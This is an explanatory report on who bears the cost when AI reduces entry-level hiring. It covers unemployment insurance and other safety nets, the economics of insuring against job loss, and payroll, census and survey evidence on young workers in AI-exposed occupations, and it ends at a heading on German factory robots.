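# Who bears the cost when AI displaces workers: safety nets for entry-level workers and the politics of protecting them

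## What is displacement, who can pay for it, and what counts as a safety net?

Displacement is the loss of work to a technology that does it instead. Power looms displaced hand weavers, and shipping containers displaced many of the dockers who carried cargo by hand. Artificial intelligence now does some of the writing, coding, bookkeeping and customer service that employers used to give to people. Economists dispute how much work it has taken, but somebody bears the cost of any loss. A safety net is the set of arrangements, mostly public, that takes part of that cost off the person who would otherwise bear it. Laws that slow a technology down or forbid a firm to use it are a different kind of policy, because they try to prevent the loss.

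### Losing a job and never getting one

An employer can cut jobs by dismissing workers, or by not replacing those who leave and hiring fewer beginners. Both may eliminate the same number of jobs, but only with dismissals can anyone identify who was displaced.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because the company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position. By that definition, 7.4 million people were displaced between January 2023 and December 2025. Technology is not among the reasons the Bureau offers respondents, and the count includes only people who had a job. The headline figures cover only the 3.3 million who had held the job for at least three years. Of these, 54,000 were aged 20 to 24, compared with 593,000 in that age group without the three-year condition.

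The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed people by reason for unemployment, sex, and age* (2026) puts total unemployment at 6.4 million in November 2026. Of these people, 44.2% had lost a job or finished a temporary one, 33.4% were re-entrants, who are coming back after time outside the labour force, and 9.4%, or 608,000, were new entrants, who have never worked. An entry-level worker is someone in, or looking for, a first job in a line of work, and many studies use ages 22 to 25 as a stand-in. The 608,000 is a poor guide to how many entry-level workers are searching, because a graduate who once had a summer job can be counted as a re-entrant. The figures also don't show how many searchers would have had an offer if an employer had not bought software instead.

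The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner, would fill part of the gap. Federal agencies and large companies would report to the Department of Labor every quarter, and their counts would include unfilled positions as well as layoffs, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* points out that it is an open question whether employers can reliably attribute even a layoff to AI. Attributing a vacancy that never opened is presumably harder.

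Most safety nets are also built around the loss of a job, and the American one shows why. In 1935 the Committee on Economic Security, the cabinet group that drafted President Roosevelt's social security plan, described unemployment compensation as a way to build up reserves while people work and pay them out when they do not. The Committee thought it best suited to "the industrial workers ordinarily steadily employed". Its actuaries assumed one week of benefit for every four weeks of contributions, and no benefit for a worker with fewer than 40 weeks of contributions. A person who has never had a job has paid in nothing and has no former wage for the scheme to replace. The Committee knew that its plan would leave many people out. Even with everyone in work, it would have reached about half of those with an occupation. The Committee wanted public jobs for the rest, but it asked officials to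 reserve these for people who were "ordinarily employed".

International standards make benefits for first-time jobseekers optional. The ILO's *Convention concerning Employment Promotion and Protection against Unemployment* (1988), a treaty of the UN's labour agency, calls on governments to protect at least 85% of employees. A separate article covers jobseekers outside any scheme. It lists ten groups, including young people who have finished their studies or vocational training, and requires benefits for any three of them. A government could choose widows, divorced people and released prisoners, or opt out of the article when it ratifies the treaty.

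### Who can end up paying

Suppose an accountancy firm has ten junior staff on $50,000 each and buys software that can do their work. It can lay them off this year, or it can keep them, let them be promoted or leave as usual, and hire nobody in their place. After a few years the firm has no junior posts in either case, and its wage bill is $500,000 a year lower. Layoffs take jobs from the current staff, whereas under the second option the loss falls only on people who would have been hired later.

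| Who pays | Ten layoffs | Ten posts left unfilled |
|---|---|---|
| The worker and family | Wages until the next job, and often a lower wage in it | Nothing for the juniors already there |
| Remaining colleagues | Extra work at once | Extra work that builds up slowly |
| The employer's owners | Severance where they owe it, and perhaps higher unemployment taxes later | Close to nothing |
| Taxpayers | Lost income tax, and any aid beyond what employers' contributions cover | Lost income tax, but little aid, because few who miss out can claim |
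| Future entrants | Fewer openings, and ten experienced rivals for those that remain | Nearly all of the lost wages |

Future entrants lose under both a layoff and a hiring freeze, because a firm that has abolished a post does not refill it. A layoff also leaves ten identifiable people, each with a last payslip and a claim. After a freeze, the ten people who would have been hired are looking for other work and don't know they would have had those jobs. An owner who has time to wait would probably prefer a freeze.

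Families can start to bear the cost before a job ends. *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance* (Hendren 2017) finds that American households cut food spending by 2.7% one to two years before a job loss, while the worker is still on full pay. Spouses who were not working also become more likely to take a job when their partner's job looks insecure. Earlier studies had estimated that spending drops by 7 to 10% when unemployment begins. Taxpayers' exposure also grows, because payroll contributions fund much of the safety net and, as AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* warns, automation would reduce the number of people paying in while increasing the number who need benefits.

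### What each instrument covers

Six instruments come up again and again in proposals for AI.

- Unemployment insurance (UI) pays part of a worker's former wage for a limited time after a job loss that was not the worker's fault. In the United States employers' payroll taxes fund it and each state sets its own rules. It covers the first months of missing wages.

- Retraining pays for a course, and sometimes for living costs during it, so that a worker can move to a different line of work. It covers the loss of a skill's value. By itself it replaces no income.

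- Wage insurance pays part of the gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. It covers the loss that remains after the person is back at work, and it needs an old wage to measure the gap from.

- A hiring subsidy pays an employer part of the cost of taking on someone from a chosen group, such as the young or the long-term unemployed. It covers the missing job offer, so it can reach a person who has never worked.

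- Public jobs are jobs that a government creates and pays for itself when private employers are not hiring enough. They cover lost wages and lost experience together.

- Unconditional cash goes to people whether or not they have worked, and whether or not they are looking for work. It covers low income from any cause, and does nothing directly about missing experience.

Wage insurance is meant for workers whose new jobs pay less than their old ones, which is a common loss. Among the long-tenured workers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey who lost full-time jobs and had found new ones by January 2026, only about 49% earned as much as before, down from about 62% two years earlier. One reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Long-Tenured Displaced Workers*, is that some skills are useful only in the job where people learned them, so the next employer does not pay for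 them.

Most people mean unemployment insurance (UI) when they talk about a safety net, but it serves entry-level workers poorly. According to *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, UI excludes almost all of them because they have too little earnings history. The same piece mentions a jobseeker's allowance, a modest weekly payment to people who are searching for work but cannot get UI. This would fall between UI and unconditional cash, since recipients would have to search for work but would not need a work history.

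### Insuring before anyone knows who will lose

Suppose fifty of a thousand junior workers will lose their jobs next year. If nobody knows which fifty, each worker can pay $500 into a fund, and the fund can give $10,000 to each one who loses a job. If everyone knows which fifty, the total loss is the same, but the other 950 have no reason to pay, and the fifty would each have to put in $10,000 to get $10,000 back, so insurance no longer works.

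Workers know some things about their own risk of losing their job that an insurer can't see. Hendren found that when a survey asked people how likely they were to lose their job in the next twelve months, their answers predicted later losses even after allowing for industry, occupation, pay, tenure and age, which an insurer could see. The people keenest to buy a policy would therefore be those most likely to claim on it. He estimated that to cover the customers it would attract, an insurer would have to charge at least 70% more than the fair price for an average worker, and more likely over 300% more. On his more generous estimates, workers would pay about 60% more than the fair price. The firm PayCheck Guardian began selling such cover in 2008 and stopped in 2009. The people in Hendren's survey were mostly over 50, so the numbers may differ for entry-level workers, who may know less about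 their employer's prospects.

This is the standard case for making everyone contribute. Compulsory contributions keep workers with secure jobs in the fund, but only people with a wage can make them. A sixteen-year-old cannot insure herself against a hiring freeze in 2032, and no employer owes her anything yet, so someone else, in practice the state, has to arrange the insurance for her.

According to the Technology Policy Institute's summary of *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if everybody could buy complete insurance, the winners from AI could and would compensate the losers. Since no such market exists, the compensation has to come from taxes, and they think that under plausible conditions a government could raise the money without distorting the economy. *The AI age requires inequality insurance*, an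 opinion article in Gulf Times, proposes writing a rule into the tax system in advance that would raise taxes on the richest 1% if inequality jumps. It concedes that the cover would be partial in an extreme case, where the necessary tax rates might discourage work.

The pool also has to be wide. Ordinary UI works because most contributors keep their jobs in any given year. The Committee on Economic Security calculated that a 3% payroll contribution from 1922 onwards would have built a reserve of about $2 billion by 1929, and that the Depression would have emptied it in little more than a year. If AI displaced workers on that scale, the people who gain from AI would have to contribute too. A wide pool also matters because nobody can be sure today which occupations will suffer. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes schemes for particular victims ("We don’t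 need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders", a reference to the American programme for workers hurt by imports) and would repair general UI first.

But political demand for protection tends to be highest once the losers are known. Edwin Witte, who directed the Committee's staff, recalls in *Major Issues in Unemployment Compensation* (1935) that President Harding appointed a commission on unemployment during the slump of 1920–21. It reported after the slump was over, and its work "resulted in precisely nothing". NELP, a workers' advocacy group, draws a similar lesson from the pandemic in *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t*. Solon and Gramm criticise acting early, arguing in *Government Won’t Help the AI Job Transition* that training schemes and income support have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. These programmes' record with participants differs a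 good deal from one type to another.

### Where bargaining power comes from

Whether protection exists in time depends partly on who has the power to demand it. Bargaining power is the ability of a worker or group to win terms from an employer or government because their refusal would harm the other side. Pay, seniority and union coverage can each be linked to bargaining power, and people often treat the three as the same thing.

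A well-paid programmer has bargaining power while the skill is scarce, because the employer takes a threat to leave seriously. If software makes the skill common, the programmer loses that bargaining power at about the time it is needed, and most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason. High pay does allow savings, which serve as a private safety net. A docker in a unionised port may earn a modest wage and still be hard to displace, because a contract binds the employer and a strike can close the port. Under a "last in, first out" rule, long service protects a worker from a partial cut but not from the closure of the whole site.

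Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that good pay or long tenure alone guarantees little. Of the 3.3 million people who lost a job they had held for at least three years, about 1.5 million worked in management, professional and related occupations. Those occupations employ many people, so the number does not indicate unusual risk, but workers in them were not exempt. Only about 45% of the 3.3 million received written notice that their job was ending.

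Anyone with higher pay, seniority or union cover counts as a better-placed worker, even with only one of the three. Economists draw a related line between insiders, who hold secure jobs, and outsiders, who are unemployed, in insecure work or trying to get in. The two groups' interests can conflict sharply. If the accountancy firm's juniors had a union, it could bargain for a promise of no layoffs and accept in return that the firm would not replace anyone who left. Every member would be safe, but outsiders, who cannot vote in the union or strike, would lose the chance to fill those jobs.

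## Are entry-level workers losing work to AI?

Some entry-level workers are probably losing work to AI in the occupations where it can do the most, mainly because employers are hiring fewer beginners. American payroll records and government records both suggest this. Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused, and a study of graduates in the summer of 2026 found no significant rise in their unemployment. Payroll data up to June 2026 show no sign of economy-wide job losses.

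Most of the research compares the job market before and after November 2022, when OpenAI's release of ChatGPT introduced the general public to generative AI, which can write text and code on request.

### Which jobs count as exposed

An employer that decides against hiring a junior analyst leaves no record of the reason, so researchers instead score occupations by their AI exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or speed up. The think tank EIG explains in *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI* that the usual method is to count the tasks AI is likely to be good at. EIG warns that a high score can mean AI helps workers as easily as it can mean AI replaces them.

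Other scores use records of what people ask AI to do. Dodini and Smith, in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, use one from Anthropic, which matches people's use of its AI model Claude to a standard list of tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. They interpret the score as the share of an occupation's tasks that generative AI can automate. It is nearly 5% for medical records technicians and among the highest for software development and web design. A usage score avoids guesses about what AI might do, but this one reflects only one company's customers.

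Economists score an occupation's exposure to AI by its tasks, so they have to score college majors indirectly. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) combines the exposure scores of the occupations that each major's recent graduates entered before ChatGPT. A major whose graduates mostly became programmers then scores high, even if its graduates now take other jobs.

Whichever AI exposure score a researcher uses, the exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, with higher pay and more graduates than other occupations. Anything else that hurt office work after 2022 will therefore look like an effect of AI, and most disagreements over the evidence stem from this problem.

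### The payroll evidence

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), by three Stanford economists, is the study that others most often try to confirm or refute. It uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The economists follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in the sample each month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using GPT-4's ratings of each task, and track employment in each group by age.

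Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by slightly less, about 4%, in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The paper reports this as a 19% gap and finds no comparable gap among experienced workers.

The 19% is how far young people's employment in exposed jobs falls short of what it would be if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. Suppose that 1,000 young people worked in each kind of job in November 2022, and that by June 2026 there were 890 in exposed jobs and 1,100 in less exposed jobs. The exposed group would be 210 short of 1,100, or about 19%. Only 110 of those 210 come from a fall in employment, and the other 100 are growth that the exposed group missed.

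The calculation also uses the less exposed group's growth to estimate what would have happened without AI. But some of that group's 100 extra workers may have wanted exposed jobs and been unable to get them. If 50 of them did, the group would have grown only to 1,050 without AI, and 890 is about 15% below that. Those 50 people would still have work, though perhaps not the work they trained for.

Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 2%, not by a fifth. Exposed occupations accounted for about 57% of this group's jobs in November 2022, and growth in other occupations made up for most of the decline in exposed ones. Over the same period, employment of people aged 35 to 40 grew by 11%.

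The gap was 15% in data up to July 2025 and has since widened to 19%. The 2025 edition reported 13% for the same month, but that figure came from a statistical model that controls for changes affecting each firm as a whole, so it is not directly comparable with the 19%.

The decline came through hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the rate at which young workers left their jobs, by dismissal or by choice, has fallen since 2022, and that it fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in barely exposed ones. Instead, a gap opened between the two groups' hiring rates. Employers overall seem to have preferred freezing hiring to laying people off. One study of unemployment insurance claims in California suggests higher rates among exposed workers with degrees, a hint that there were some layoffs too.

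The best clue that AI is involved is that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where, according to Anthropic's records, people often have Claude do tasks for them. It fell by roughly 10% for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) of this kind of use, and the link weakens steadily with age. Working on tasks with Claude is not linked to such a decline, and among workers in their forties it is linked to slightly higher employment. In the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the labour force, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%. The fall was smallest in the states that use it least. These patterns don't prove that AI caused the declines, but a general slump in office work would not obviously produce them.

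One proposed explanation is that AI is good at knowledge that someone has written down. A trainee bookkeeper mostly knows what the textbook teaches, while a senior one also knows which client always pays late and what to do about it. Occupations that rely on textbook knowledge had slower employment growth among young workers, but this link is no longer statistically significant among occupations with similar shares of graduates. The link between learning on the job and employment growth among older workers is more robust.

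The losses vary by occupation and sex. The July 2026 release of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly figures shows a large decline in employment among young software developers, a marked decline among young customer service staff, and growth among young home health aides. Women have lost more than men, mainly because more of them work in occupations exposed to AI.

Pay has changed much less. Base salaries of young workers in exposed jobs have followed roughly the same path as everyone else's, and so has starting pay for new hires. The data leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in the well-paid exposed jobs. An article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas also reports that wages in AI-exposed sectors are not falling, and attributes young workers' employment losses to a low rate of finding jobs.

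### What government records show

ADP's customers are larger than average and may not be typical, so it helps to check its data against official records. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses Census Bureau data that link employers to their employees. These records don't include occupations, so Tucker ranks industries within states (insurance in Ohio, say) by their exposure to AI. After ChatGPT appeared, hiring of people aged 22 to 24 fell immediately in the most exposed fifth. Over the next ten quarters, their employment there fell by 12% after statistical adjustment, mainly because of the drop in hiring, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries.

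The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but Tucker attributes the recovery to a smaller base of young workers. The rate measures hires as a share of the people already employed. If a firm with 100 young workers hires 40 a year, its rate is 40%. If it shrinks to 80 young workers and hires 32, its rate is still 40%, though it hires eight fewer people a year.

Neither study follows people who don't get hired. Orr and colleagues come closest, because they link graduates' degree records to their earnings wherever they end up working. They divide majors into ten groups by exposure to AI and compare graduating classes with the class of 2022. According to the Census Bureau's summary of *Graduating into Disruption*, employment among the most exposed new graduates initially fell by 5 percentage points, and their earnings fell by 13%.

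This 13% loss is compatible with the flat salaries in the payroll data because the two numbers measure different things. A computer science graduate who takes a low-paid job in a shop has left the exposed occupations, so her pay doesn't lower the average for software developers. The records that Orr and colleagues use still count her as a computer science graduate. They find that graduates of the most exposed majors moved from well-paid sectors such as information and professional services towards retail, restaurants and hotels, and that this explains part of the loss.

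Hill (2026), in the education newsletter *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, notes that earnings in the most exposed group had already weakened before ChatGPT and that the study can't separate AI from other causes. Hill adds that the gaps narrow as graduates get further from college and switch jobs, but don't close within the period the data cover. Older recessions provide better evidence on whether such losses last for years.

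Growth in the number of graduates could also be making first jobs harder to get. EIG reports that enrolment in the degrees most exposed to AI was 8% higher last year than in 2017, despite a notable decline in computer science. If more people are competing for the same first jobs, some will do worse whether or not AI has taken any of those jobs.

### What else could have caused it

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say they have not estimated AI's causal effect. Of the rival explanations they tested, education weakens the case for AI most. Before adjustment, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves that gap to 9 points. In a second sample, of firms with records since 2021, the same adjustment reduces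 the gap from 19 points to 6, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

How much weight to put on this depends on why education matters. If something separate from AI, such as disrupted teaching in the pandemic, made recent graduates harder to employ, the lower numbers are nearer the truth. But if graduates are suffering because AI does well at what a degree teaches, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. The paper treats the two estimates as the ends of a range. It also finds that in occupations with few graduates, where disrupted college teaching should matter little, exposed jobs still did worse than unexposed ones for workers up to age 30.

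The timing also casts doubt on chatbots as the main cause. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, but Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs had begun to deteriorate before then, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite that work as a reason for caution. The payroll data have the same problem. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed during the pandemic, up to mid-2020, and have since lost about 30, so roughly 13 points of the loss only reverse the earlier gain.

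The remaining 17 points are the stronger evidence. The gap had returned to its 2018–2019 level by late 2022, so a correction after the pandemic should have ended there, but the decline has continued for more than three years since. Pandemic after-effects are a poor explanation for the later decline, though this doesn't show that AI caused it.

The early decline is harder to attribute to AI. Tucker and Orr and colleagues both find an almost immediate effect after ChatGPT's release, but few firms had probably rebuilt their junior jobs around a chatbot by the spring of 2023. Some may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do. The Stanford lab notes that with the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that the earlier falls probably had other causes.

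Rising interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. *Looking for the Ladder*, by Iscenko and Curto Millet, makes this argument against the Stanford study. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied with a measure of how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. Occupations that respond more tend to be less exposed to AI. Construction, for example, responds strongly and is barely exposed. Adjusting for interest rates left the 18-point gap unchanged. But the measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher borrowing costs affected technology firms and consultancies.

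Tucker tested the effect of monetary policy differently, by tracing how each industry normally reacts to unexpected changes in it. Monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment by mid-2025. If that share applies to the whole 12% fall, monetary policy would account for up to about 3 points, leaving at least 9 for other causes, including AI. Tucker found no sign that interest rates explain the rapid fall in hiring.

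Remote work may explain some of the apparent effect of AI on entry-level jobs. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements, and find that the link between AI exposure and employment weakens considerably once they account for remote work, presumably because beginners are harder to train when nobody is in the office. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to payroll data and still found that exposure predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. More data of the same sort may not settle the question, because the jobs people can do from home are largely the same jobs that AI can help with.

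The simplest explanation for young workers' difficulties is that employers have been hiring fewer people of every kind. *Class of 2026*, from EPI, a Washington think tank close to the unions, attributes much of graduates' trouble to a low hiring rate and notes that the information sector, which has been losing jobs, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) finds that an overall fall in job openings accounts for the largest share of young workers' worsening position between April 2023 and December 2025. It also finds that demand for AI-related jobs accounts for a meaningful share, especially among graduates entering the job market. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) points to weak summer hiring of teenagers in sectors that AI hardly affects.

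A general hiring freeze hurts young people most because they are the ones who need to be hired. It could hurt young workers in AI-exposed jobs more, since those jobs more often require a degree and people enter them later, at 22 or older. But the payroll data show a similar divergence among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, where this explanation shouldn't apply. A freeze probably explains much of the difficulty 23-year-olds face in the job market, but it explains less well why 23-year-old customer service agents have done so much worse than care workers of the same age.

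In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the Stanford economists report that improvements to their data processing left the raw pattern much the same but made the estimates that compare occupations within the same firm less stable. These estimates, which were the headline result in 2025, still point towards a decline, but they now depend more on the researcher's choices. Losing some confidence in them matters because a comparison within firms rules out the possibility that young people in exposed occupations simply work for struggling companies.

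### Why surveys and job advertisements give different answers

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, make the best case that AI has had little effect on entry-level employment so far. They use the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, and look at people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree and who are no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so they compare the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They also compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees.

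Fairlie and Wu find that graduates' unemployment did not spike in the summer of 2026 or rise significantly relative to either comparison group. Their broader measure adds the "sidelined unemployed", people who say they want a job but aren't actively looking. This generally raises the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but 2026 still does not stand out. When they include occupational characteristics, they find some evidence of a link between unemployment and the availability of remote work.

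This careful result is evidence against the more alarming forecasts for the class of 2026, but it is weaker evidence against the payroll findings. It compares 2026 with the previous four years, so if employers cut back in 2023, the baseline already includes those cuts. The unemployment rate also counts graduates who are waiting tables as employed. And the losses that Orr and colleagues find are largest in the most exposed majors. If those majors produce a tenth of all graduates, a 5-percentage-point fall in their employment rate adds only half a percentage point to the share of all new graduates without work, which a household survey could easily miss.

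The American Community Survey, a larger survey run by the Census Bureau, only partly matches the ADP data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by about 13 points in the ADP sample but by about 2 points in the Census survey, where the true figure could be zero. The two sources nearly match within professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the Census survey shows exposed young workers doing better than others. The Census Bureau also changed its weights for the 2024 survey to allow for immigration, and without weights the overall increase is nearly 5 points. The 19% figure may well be about right for offices like those in the ADP sample, but these results don't support applying it to all young Americans.

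Job advertisements show employers' demand for workers before anyone is hired. Dodini and Smith, economists at the Dallas Fed, compare Texas advertisements for jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same industry, which removes the effect of a slump across a whole industry, such as technology. For each additional 10 percentage points of an occupation's tasks that AI can automate, advertisements had fallen by an extra 5% by the end of 2023 and by about 8% by early 2025. National data give similar results. Established firms cut their advertisements about as much as the market as a whole, so the cause isn't simply that new companies need fewer people. The decline was also gradual, which fits an AI explanation better than a sudden drop in early 2023 would.

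Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of hiring. Employers in farming, construction and personal services rarely advertise online, and firms may post jobs they have little intention of filling. More important for studying entry-level workers, advertisements don't show workers' ages, so researchers have to sort them by the experience they ask for. Dodini and Smith find that fewer than half explicitly require more than two years.

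Iscenko and Curto Millet look at advertisements for both junior and senior jobs because, if AI replaces beginners in particular, junior openings should fall faster than senior ones. New York Fed researchers, quoted by the AI firm IntuitionLabs, found that hiring at the two levels moved "broadly in parallel" in occupations highly exposed to AI, and thought it hard to blame AI alone for the slowdown in entry-level hiring.

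That finding and the payroll gap can both be true. Suppose an occupation usually has 100 openings a year for juniors and 100 for seniors, and both fall to 80. The twenty seniors who miss out mostly stay in their current jobs, but the twenty juniors have no job to stay in. Employment then falls among young workers and holds steady among older ones, even though employers have cut both kinds of opening equally. So the age pattern alone is weaker evidence than it first appears that AI replaces beginners in particular, though the twenty juniors miss out on work either way.

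| Kind of data | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| ADP payroll | Age, occupation and pay, month by month, for millions of workers | New firms, most very small firms, and people with no job |
| Census employer records, as Tucker uses them | Hiring and departures by age, industry and state | Occupations |
| Graduate earnings records, as Orr and colleagues use them | Work and pay by major, in whatever job the graduate finds | The reason for a bad outcome |
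| Household surveys | People without work, including those who have stopped looking | Small groups, and whether a job suits the person's training |
| Online advertisements | Employers' demand, almost at once | Whether anyone got the job, and how old they were |

The sources agree most closely that AI's effect on the economy as a whole has been small so far. Atkinson and Yamco, also at the Dallas Fed, calculate that if every job lost by young workers in the most exposed occupations had turned into unemployment, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022. Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced total online job advertisements in Texas by about 2.6% in 2025. People aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the ADP sample when ChatGPT appeared, so even steep job losses among them barely change the national total. Those losses would not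 have triggered support that starts only when national unemployment rises noticeably.

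## What does a lost or missed first job cost, and who paid in earlier waves of automation?

A graduate who misses out on a first job nearly always finds some work eventually, so most of the harm comes from starting late or in a worse job. Economists use the term "scarring" for a lasting loss of earnings or health caused by unemployment or by entering a weak job market. It is too early to know how today's graduates will be doing in ten years, but people who left education in past recessions lost about half a year's pay on average. An experienced worker typically loses much more in a mass layoff. When robots arrived in German factories, though, the plants mostly kept the workers they had and hired fewer young ones.

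### How long a bad start lasts

Pay grows fastest at the beginning of a career. *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults* (von Wachter, 2020) reports that in the first ten years of work, wages rise by about 60% on average, and annual earnings, which also reflect longer hours, roughly double. People have about seven employers in that time, and the typical move is to a better-paying firm. Job changes and pay growth then slow.

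Researchers measure the cost of a bad start by comparing people who finished their education in places and years with different unemployment rates. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) does this for Canadian men who left university between 1976 and 1995. A rise of 5 percentage points in youth unemployment, roughly the difference between a boom and a recession, cut their earnings by about 9% in the first year. The loss shrank to 4% after five years and 2% after nine, and disappeared after about ten. Some students might have delayed graduating until the market improved, so the economists repeated the calculation using the year each man should have finished, given when he started, and got nearly the same result.

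The graduates who entered the job market in bad years started at smaller firms that paid less, and many recovered by moving to better ones. Working for lower-paying employers explains up to 40 to 50% of the lasting loss in earnings. A downturn two or three years into a career did much less harm than one at the start.

American estimates tend to be larger. Kahn (2010), in *The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college*, studied white men who graduated between 1979 and 1989. The American Prospect reports that she found each extra percentage point of unemployment lowered their starting wages by 6 to 7%, more than three times the Canadian figure. Part of the difference may be that youth unemployment, the Canadian measure, fluctuates more than overall unemployment. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that Kahn's losses lasted longer because many of her graduates entered the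 severe recession of the early 1980s. Summarizing the whole literature, Von Wachter concludes that a typical recession cuts entrants' earnings by 10 to 15% at first and that the effect fades over ten to fifteen years.

Suppose a graduate who would have earned $55,000 a year earns 10% less in her first year, 9% less in her second, and so on, down to 1% less in her tenth. Over the decade she loses 55% of one year's pay, or $30,250. Discounting later years at 3% a year reduces this to about $27,800. Both figures assume her normal pay would have stayed flat. If it would have doubled steadily to $110,000 by year ten, the same percentage gaps would cost her about $40,000 before discounting.

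The flat version, a loss of 5.5% of ten years' earnings, is close to what researchers find. Oreopoulos and colleagues put the loss at about 5%. Schwandt and von Wachter (2018), in *Unlucky Cohorts*, cover everyone who entered the American labour market between 1976 and 2015, with or without a degree, and estimate that a 3-point rise in the unemployment rate costs an entrant about 60% of a year's earnings in total. Orr and colleagues found a 13% first-year loss among graduates of the majors most exposed to AI, which would cost about $39,000 if it closed evenly over ten years, though that pace is a guess. Sperling and Waldman (2026), in *The Solution to the AI Catch-22*, point out that Orr and colleagues liken this loss to graduating into a large recession.

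Losses vary widely around the average. Oreopoulos and colleagues rank graduates by what people from their college and major usually earn. Those at the bottom lose 8% of their earnings over ten years, almost twice as much as the median graduate and more than four times as much as those at the top. Top graduates catch up within two to four years. Graduates at the bottom move up more slowly, and changing jobs gets harder once people marry and buy homes, so some never reach the better firms. In the United States, non-white entrants and people who didn't finish high school lose the most. Food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, make up part of the loss, so taxpayers share it. Poverty still rises for up to six years among entrants who never went to college.

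The earnings gap can also reopen. Schwandt and von Wachter (2020), in *Socio-Economic Decline and Death*, followed Americans who entered work around the deep recession of 1982 until they were 50. Their earnings had recovered by their mid-thirties, but by their mid-forties they were again earning less than people who had started in better times. They were also more likely to be divorced, childless or disabled. From their late thirties they died at higher rates, mainly of heart, lung and liver disease and drug overdoses. The class of 1982 faced unemployment 3.9 points higher, and by extrapolation its members would live six to nine months less if the higher death rates continued into old age. The estimate rests mainly on one recession. Death records also don't show where a person first looked for work, so the economists inferred it from the state of birth and typical migration.

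### Set against a mass layoff

In their classic 1993 study of Pennsylvania, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms had lasting losses of about 25% of their former earnings per year. Davis and von Wachter added up such losses in 2011 for American men who had been in their jobs for at least three years. In present value, a mass layoff cost these men 1.4 years of former earnings if it happened when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it happened when unemployment was above 8%.

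By this measure experienced workers lose far more. A man of 45 on $80,000 would lose $112,000 in good times and $224,000 in bad ones, compared with about $30,000 for the graduate. His next employer may not pay for his skills, and his years of rapid pay growth are behind him. She can recover by changing jobs, which is easiest at her age. Health suffers in both groups. *Unlucky Cohorts* also cites evidence that mature workers who lose their jobs die at higher rates for years afterwards.

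But the two figures average over different people. The layoff studies cover only workers who lost a job, while the scarring studies cover everyone who entered in a bad year, including those who got the job they wanted. If a cohort lost an average of 0.6 years' pay per person and the whole loss fell on one entrant in five, each of those would lose three years' pay, slightly more than the laid-off man in a deep recession. The real losses are surely more spread out, but a graduate who can't get into her occupation at all probably loses a good deal more than $30,000.

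The total cost also depends on how many people are affected. In 2019, about 46 million Americans, over 30% of the prime-age labour force, had entered the labour market during a year with a recession. A moderate loss for each of that many people can add up to more than a severe loss for a few.

### Who paid when robots came to German factories

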